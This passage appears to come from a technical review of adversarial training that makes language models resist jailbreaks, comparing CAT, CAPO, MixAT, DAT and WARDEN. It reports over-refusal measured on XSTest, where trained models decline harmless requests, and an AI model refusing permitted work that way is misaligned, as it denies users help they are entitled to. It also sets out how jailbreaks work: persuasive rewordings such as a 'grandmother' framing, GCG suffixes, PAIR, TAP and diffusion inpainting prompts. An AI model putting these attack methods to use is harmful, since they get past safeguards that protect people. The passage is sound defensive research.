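A smaller perturbation radius can also help. Fu and Wang trained Vicuna-7B with radii from 0 to 0.1 and found that CAT's win rate fell quickly as the radius grew. The radius can't be the only factor, because Hu and colleagues effectively removed the radius limit and still preserved MMLU scores. Their version of CAT differs from the original in several other ways, so their result doesn't show which change prevented the damage.

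Dékány and colleagues also trained a CAT version of Zephyr for two passes through the data instead of five, which preserved more capability but did not improve compliance. The shorter run scored higher than the full-length run on ARC-Easy (81.5% vs. 78.2%) and MT-Bench (57.4 vs. 53.7). Its XSTest compliance was slightly lower (45.6% vs. 50.0%), so the model had already learned to over-refuse in the first two passes.

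CAPO, which drops the utility data and compares the model with its original version, refused less than CAT in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO answered 90% of the Harmless requests, compared with 65% for CAT, and was also more robust to GCG and PAIR. On Gemma, both answered every request. CAPO didn't prevent the loss of conversational ability. Gemma's MT-Bench score fell from 5.76 to 4.58 out of ten, about the same as with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues didn't run XSTest, so CAPO's advantage may not extend to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

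A developer can also weaken the training after it has finished. With low-rank adapters, each trained layer has the weights

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB,$$

where $W_0$ holds the original weights, $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's matrices, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives back the original model, and values in between give a partial version of the training without another run. Between 0 and 1, Dékány and colleagues' Zephyr models lost little capability, and some scores even improved slightly. For MixAT, they found that values from 0.5 to 1 gave good robustness with minimal losses. CAT's attack success rate fell more slowly as $\lambda$ increased, so a CAT model needs more of its adapter's strength, and the refusals that come with it, to get the same protection.

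## Adding discrete prompts and broader data to continuous training

CAT trains a model to refuse HarmBench-style requests reliably, but the model often fails to refuse when an attacker rewords them. MixAT and DAT add reworded requests to the training data and run the continuous attack on those too. MixAT uses a language model to rewrite requests persuasively, while DAT generates the new wordings with a diffusion language model. Both methods greatly reduce the any-attack success rate without a suffix search.

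### How MixAT attacks a reworded request

MixAT uses the same losses, fixed refusal and ten-step attack as CAT, and changes the prompt that the attack starts from. Each training step goes as follows:

1. With probability one half, replace the harmful requests in the batch with persuasive rewordings, using strategies picked at random from the 40 in PAP. Otherwise, keep the plain requests.
2. Look up the prompt's embeddings and run projected gradient descent toward the harmful answer, within a radius of 0.075.
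3. Compute the toward, away and utility losses and update the adapters.

The cake request might become "My grandmother baked the forbidden cake every winter, and I'd love to keep the tradition alive. Could you walk me through it?" The attacker then shifts the embeddings of this longer prompt toward "Sure, here is how to bake the forbidden cake". Writing $R(x)$ for the rewordings of $x$, the perturbation set for these batches is

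$$T_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

The balls are as small as CAT's, but there is now one around every rewording.

Dékány and colleagues compared MixAT with two simpler methods. One trains only on the rewordings, with no continuous attack. The other, DualAT, alternates between batches of rewordings and batches of continuous attacks on plain requests, so it never perturbs a rewording. The table gives the results on Zephyr 7B in percent, with attack success rates first and XSTest compliance last.

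| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, retrained | 25 | 27.5 | 55 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rewordings alone | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

In their text, Dékány and colleagues give MixAT's any-attack rate as 12.5% instead of 15%. The lower figure probably leaves out the human-written jailbreaks, since the other attacks together succeeded on 12.5% of requests.

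Training on rewordings alone protects against attacks that reword the request, but not against suffixes and human-written jailbreaks. CAT is weak mainly against reworded requests. MixAT does not train on PAIR or TAP, two attacks that reword requests, yet neither got a harmful answer from the MixAT model. This supports the idea that CAT fails on reworded requests because its training includes too few wordings.

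The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds also varies less for MixAT than for CAT. It was 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% in three rounds of attacks on one MixAT model, whereas CAT's ranged from 40% to 70%. On the 240-request test, which left out GCG, it was 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT.

MixAT's training run is shorter than CAT's, but that doesn't explain its robustness, because a CAT model trained on the same shortened schedule had an any-attack rate of 75%.

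### How many rewordings the training needs

MixAT and DualAT differ in the table by only three requests out of 40. Dékány and colleagues provide better evidence from a sweep in which they trained Zephyr with both methods, using rewordings in 10% to 90% of batches. MixAT had the lower any-attack rate at eight of the nine settings and averaged 14%, compared with 38% for DualAT. Perturbing the rewordings therefore seems to work better than alternating between the two kinds of attack.

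Using rewordings in just 10% of batches made the model much more robust, with an any-attack rate of 22.5% for MixAT compared with 75% for the short CAT run. Larger shares lowered the rate further but not steadily (it was 5% at a share of 60% and 20% at 70%), so the sweep doesn't identify a best setting.

MixAT's advantage on XSTest is less certain. The default setting scored 74.0%, one of the higher results in the sweep, where compliance averaged 59% for MixAT and 53% for DualAT. XSTest scores also vary widely between training seeds.

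The setting in which every harmful training prompt was a perturbed rewording is worth repeating. Zephyr trained this way complied with 93.6% of XSTest requests and had an any-attack rate of only 12.5%. The model trained on unperturbed rewordings had almost the same compliance. Plain harmful commands may therefore cause much of the over-refusal by teaching the model to refuse short requests on sensitive topics. Without them, however, the model answered three of the 40 plain harmful requests. The perturbed setting was run only once, and a model with plain requests in just 10% of batches scored only 53.6% on XSTest.

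### Larger models and lost helpfulness

MixAT lowered the any-attack success rate on every model Dékány and colleagues tried, but Mistral 7B remained quite vulnerable. Each cell shows the any-attack success rate, then XSTest compliance, both in percent.

| Model | CAT | Rewordings alone | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95 / 68.8 | 100 / 85.2 | 52.5 / 55.2 | not tested |
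| Llama 3 8B | 82.5 / 48.4 | 70 / 84.4 | 25 / 40.0 | 15 / 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5 / 73.2 | 67.5 / 92.4 | 12.5 / 59.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5 / 52.4 | 85 / 71.6 | 15 / 40.4 | 5 / 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5 / 42.0 | 100 / 92.0 | 7.5 / 47.2 | not tested |

Dékány and colleagues describe MixAT as more robust and more useful than earlier methods. That holds for Zephyr, but four of the five models here refused more XSTest requests when trained with MixAT than with CAT. MixAT also weakened conversational ability. Qwen2.5 14B scored 62.3 on MT-Bench with MixAT, more than nine points lower than with CAT. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 73.3 to 65.7 with CAT and to 55.6 with MixAT. For these models, MixAT provides much better protection than CAT but leaves them less helpful.

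### Adding suffixes, and preparing attacks in advance

GCG remained MixAT's main weakness. One version of MixAT added GCG suffixes to 10% of the harmful prompts, reworded 45% and left 45% as plain requests, then ran the continuous attack on top of all three. On the three models that Dékány and colleagues tested, adding suffixes cut the number of requests on which GCG succeeded from 16 of 120 to 3, and the number on which at least one attack succeeded from 22 to 11. An eightfold increase in training time is a lot for a gain that comes mostly from one attack, though a developer worried about suffixes might accept it.

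The MixAT paper also tested whether the attacks have to target the current model. In a static version of MixAT, all the attacks were generated on the original model before training. The any-attack rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 (the paper's text gives 52.5%). Because the trainer picks rewordings at random without trying them on the model, the static version probably loses mainly the up-to-date continuous attack.

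Some of the lost robustness on Llama 3 may be due to the model refusing less often. The static model complied with 56.0% of XSTest requests, versus 40.0% for ordinary MixAT, and scored about five points higher on MT-Bench. On Zephyr, compliance hardly changed but PAIR's success rate rose from 0% to 20%, so the fresh attacks do seem to have helped there.

### DAT: generating prompts from the harmful answer

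Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training for language models has concentrated on the wrong error, which is failing to find the worst shift around a given prompt. A stronger inner search reduces this error. But training can also start from too few prompts, and then a model may refuse an elaborate attack while answering the same request in the past tense or in another language. Such prompts are ordinary text that the training data did not cover.

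Adversarial prompts can be data-specific, meaning they tend to draw a harmful answer from any model trained on similar text, or model-specific, meaning they exploit a quirk of one model. GCG suffixes are mostly model-specific. Distributional adversarial training (DAT) generates data-specific prompts and uses the continuous attack to address model-specific weaknesses.

To find data-specific prompts, the trainer needs the reverse of what a chat model provides. A chat model gives the probability of an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$, whereas the trainer wants likely prompts for a given harmful answer, $q(x\mid y)$. Diffusion language models make this possible because they fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The trainer fixes the answer and has the model fill in a prompt before it. DAT then works in four steps:

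1. Take the harmful behaviors in HarmBench's training set, each with the opening of a compliant answer.
2. Generate 1,000 prompts per behavior with LLaDA-8B-Base, a diffusion model with no chat training.
3. Send each prompt to the model that is about to be trained, grade its answers with StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 most harmful per behavior. This leaves 1,600 prompts, which implies 100 behaviors.
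4. Run CAT's continuous attack on these prompts and train the model to refuse, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty on ordinary prompts.

### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}$ be the expected loss under attack over the natural prompts that go with harmful answers, and let $\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}$ be the same quantity over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

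$$\big|\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\;\le\;2M\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of natural and generated prompts for a harmful answer. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With $M=5$ and $\tau=0.1$, for example, the two losses could differ by at most 1.

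The proof bounds the difference between the two expected losses for each harmful answer by $2M$ times the distance between the two prompt distributions, then averages over answers. A better diffusion model lowers $\tau$, so a low loss on its prompts is stronger evidence that the loss on natural prompts is also low.

But Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\tau$, and the bound is informative only when $\tau$ is well below 1. At $\tau=1$ it allows a difference of $2M$, the largest possible between two numbers in that range. The loss in their experiments also isn't bounded, because the away term has no lower limit and they removed the cut-offs. They note that clipping the loss would satisfy the assumption.

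DAT's training prompts don't follow the diffusion model's distribution either, because the trainer keeps only the 16 most harmful of every 1,000. The theorem averages over all harmful answers, while the training data covers about 100. The theorem is best read as a reason to use broad training data rather than a guarantee about the finished model.

### How much DAT improves robustness

Hu and colleagues tested DAT, the released models from MixAT with GCG, and a model trained on the generated prompts without a continuous attack. The table also includes their results for CAT, which they tested against the same attacks. All rates are percentages.

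| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| | Generated prompts alone | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
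| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama 3, CAT and training on generated prompts alone have the same any-attack rate, but inpainting defeated the CAT model and Best-of-N defeated the model trained on generated prompts. DAT needs both continuous training and generated prompts to resist both attacks. Adding continuous training didn't help against inpainting, which succeeded 23% of the time without it and 32% with it, though that difference could be chance.

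DAT's lead over MixAT depends almost entirely on the inpainting attack. Without it, the any-attack rate on Llama 3 would be between 4% and 10% for MixAT with GCG and between 8% and 18% for DAT. The inpainting test also favors DAT because DAT and the attack both use a diffusion model to write prompts, although for different requests. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with past-tense and translated requests but test neither. On PAIR, the closest to an independent test of new wordings, MixAT did slightly better on Llama 3 and DAT did slightly better on Qwen.

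Inpainting is still a realistic threat, since its prompts are fluent text that anyone could type. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) introduced the attack in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*. With 100 inpainting prompts per request, they got at least one harmful answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 on 53% of requests. They also tested a Llama 3 model trained with MixAT, where GCG and PAIR each succeeded on 1% of requests and inpainting on 88%, using 2,000 prompts per request. These tests by other researchers therefore confirmed both MixAT's resistance to GCG and PAIR and its weakness to inpainting.

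The number of attempts matters when reading these rates. If each prompt works independently with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

With the 1,024 prompts that Hu and colleagues used, a rate of 88% requires a $p$ of only about 0.21%, 77% requires 0.14%, and 32% requires 0.04%. The true averages are probably higher, because some requests are much easier to attack than others. Still, DAT may matter mainly against attackers who can send hundreds of prompts.

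MixAT may fail against inpainting because its 40 persuasion strategies produce a narrower range of wording than a diffusion model does. This is more likely than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that it fails because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. Only a tenth of its harmful prompts contain GCG suffixes, and nearly half are fluent rewordings that no one optimized against the model.

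### Which generated prompts help

An experiment by Hu and colleagues supports the coverage argument. As they raised the number of generated prompts per behavior from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%.

The choice of prompts mattered at least as much. A model trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of each 1,000 resisted inpainting on 39% of requests, compared with 78% for one trained on the 16 most effective, at equal compliance. Even training on a single effective prompt per behavior did better than training on the 16 least effective, at 46%. Extra data alone therefore doesn't account for DAT's robustness, and filtering for effective prompts seems essential.

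The comparison with CAT is less tightly controlled. Hu and colleagues say they tuned all settings on CAT and transferred them to DAT, but the settings they list for Llama 3 give DAT half the learning rate, half the batch size and a larger weight on the Kullback–Leibler penalty. These differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 88% to 32% on inpainting, but they could affect the smaller gaps.

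DAT also lowered Qwen's ARC-Easy accuracy from 86.2% to 81.6%, whereas CAT lowered it only to 85.6%. On Llama 3, DAT barely changed the multiple-choice scores.

### The cost of generating the prompts

Hu and colleagues don't report how long the prompts took to generate or how many diffusion steps they used. DAT follows Lüdke and colleagues' sampler, which takes 64 steps per prompt, with one forward pass per step. As a rough estimate, generating 1,000 prompts for each behavior at that setting would take 64,000 forward passes per behavior, a quarter of the number in one 500-step GCG search, and 6.4 million for all 100 behaviors.

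If these passes ran as fast as those in Mazeika and colleagues' GCG searches, generating the prompts would take about 8 A100-hours. Estimating from the amount of arithmetic gives about 26 A100-hours, assuming that each pass covers perhaps 90 tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model and that the A100 runs at a third of its peak speed. Dékány and colleagues' CAT run on Zephyr took 13 A100-hours, so generating the prompts may take about as much compute as CAT training, or twice as much.

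Filtering takes additional compute because the target model has to answer all 100,000 prompts and a grader has to score the answers. Generating the prompts doesn't involve the target, so a developer could reuse the unfiltered prompts for other models and repeat only the filtering. DAT therefore takes more compute than CAT, but probably much less than running a full suffix search for every training prompt.

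### Giving more weight to the hardest attacks

Instead of adding prompts, Zhang and colleagues change how much each attacked prompt counts. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the adversarial loss evenly over a batch, so a rare prompt on which the model still fails badly has little influence. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, trains on the worst reweighting of the batch within a set Kullback–Leibler distance $\eta$ of equal weights. By convex duality, for a batch with adversarial losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$, this worst case equals

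$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda\eta+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the computation stable. In the weight update, prompt $i$ then counts in proportion to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$.

If four prompts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, an ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. With $\lambda+\kappa=1$, the prompt with loss 4 gets 87% of the weight, and with $\lambda+\kappa=10$ it gets 31%. The trainer can learn $\lambda$ along with the model or recompute the best value for every batch.

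On Mistral 7B with CAPO, the average attack success rate was 53.6% with a fixed $\lambda$, 36.9% with a learned $\lambda$, and 20.6% with a recomputed $\lambda$. Ordinary CAPO gave 44.1%, so fixing $\lambda$ was worse than using ordinary CAPO. The distance $\eta$ also needs tuning, because too large a value concentrates training on a few prompts.

The gains over CAT and MixAT were smaller. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks against each model, followed by the share of the 40 Harmless requests that the model answered, both in percent.

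| Model | Base method | Without reweighting | $\lambda$ learned | $\lambda$ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5 / 90 | 3.9 / 100 | 6.3 / 97.5 |
| | CAPO | 22.6 / 97.5 | 19.8 / 55 | 12.1 / 47.5 |
| | MixAT | 1.3 / 97.5 | 0 / 100 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3 / 100 | 0 / 65 | 4.5 / 100 |
| | MixAT | 3.1 / 90 | 1.3 / 100 | not tested |

Some of the lowest attack rates come with heavy over-refusal. Zephyr stopped answering half of the harmless requests after CAPO training, and Llama 3 refused about a third after CAT. The MixAT results look better, but they compare new training runs with released models, so they don't isolate the effect of the reweighting. Differences between runs can be just as large. The released CAT model for Llama 3 had an average attack rate of 1.3%, compared with 4.5% for the retrained model with a recomputed $\lambda$.

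Zhang and colleagues also did not test attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR and TAP, which are CAT's main weakness. They used only plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They report neither an any-attack rate nor XSTest scores, so it remains unclear whether reweighting would narrow the gap between CAT and MixAT.

The WARDEN paper describes the method's compute use as comparable to that of the methods it builds on, but it lists no run times, only a total of at least 1,162 GPU-hours for all its experiments. This is plausible because reweighting needs no extra passes through the model. Recomputing $\lambda$ means solving an equation in one unknown for each batch, which takes almost no time compared with a ten-step attack.

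### A return to searched text, and use by AI companies

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, drop the continuous attack altogether when training models to ignore the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. They found that perturbing the input embeddings was faster but not effective, so they use PAIR to search for attack text, with up to 240 attempts per training example against the current model. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 288 H200-hours. MixAT took less than two H200-hours on a Llama model of the same size, though with far fewer examples.

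The search produced a robust model. The TAP attack, which was not used in training, succeeded against it on 12.2% of examples with up to 800 attempts each, compared with 84.6% against an earlier defense trained on fixed attack templates. Average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Part of the gain comes from a new loss that, like CAPO's, compares the trained model's output on the attacked input with the original model's output on the clean input.

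Chen and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the attacks they had already found, without searching for new ones. TAP's success rate against that model was 12.5%, compared with 90.1% against the earlier defense. Training on attacks prepared in advance worked well here, unlike in the static version of MixAT, so a developer could run one compute-intensive search and reuse the results to train several models.

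The failure of embedding attacks in prompt injection may not extend to jailbreaks, because a model under prompt injection has to ignore the attacker and finish the user's task, which is harder to teach than a fixed refusal. But the failure suggests that continuous training isn't a general substitute for text search.

None of these studies shows whether AI companies use embedding or latent adversarial training on the models they deploy. The researchers trained open models, and their tests of closed models measured only how often attacks succeed. Those success rates aren't enough to determine how a company trained its model, because a deployed product may combine several defenses. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has multiple proprietary defenses.
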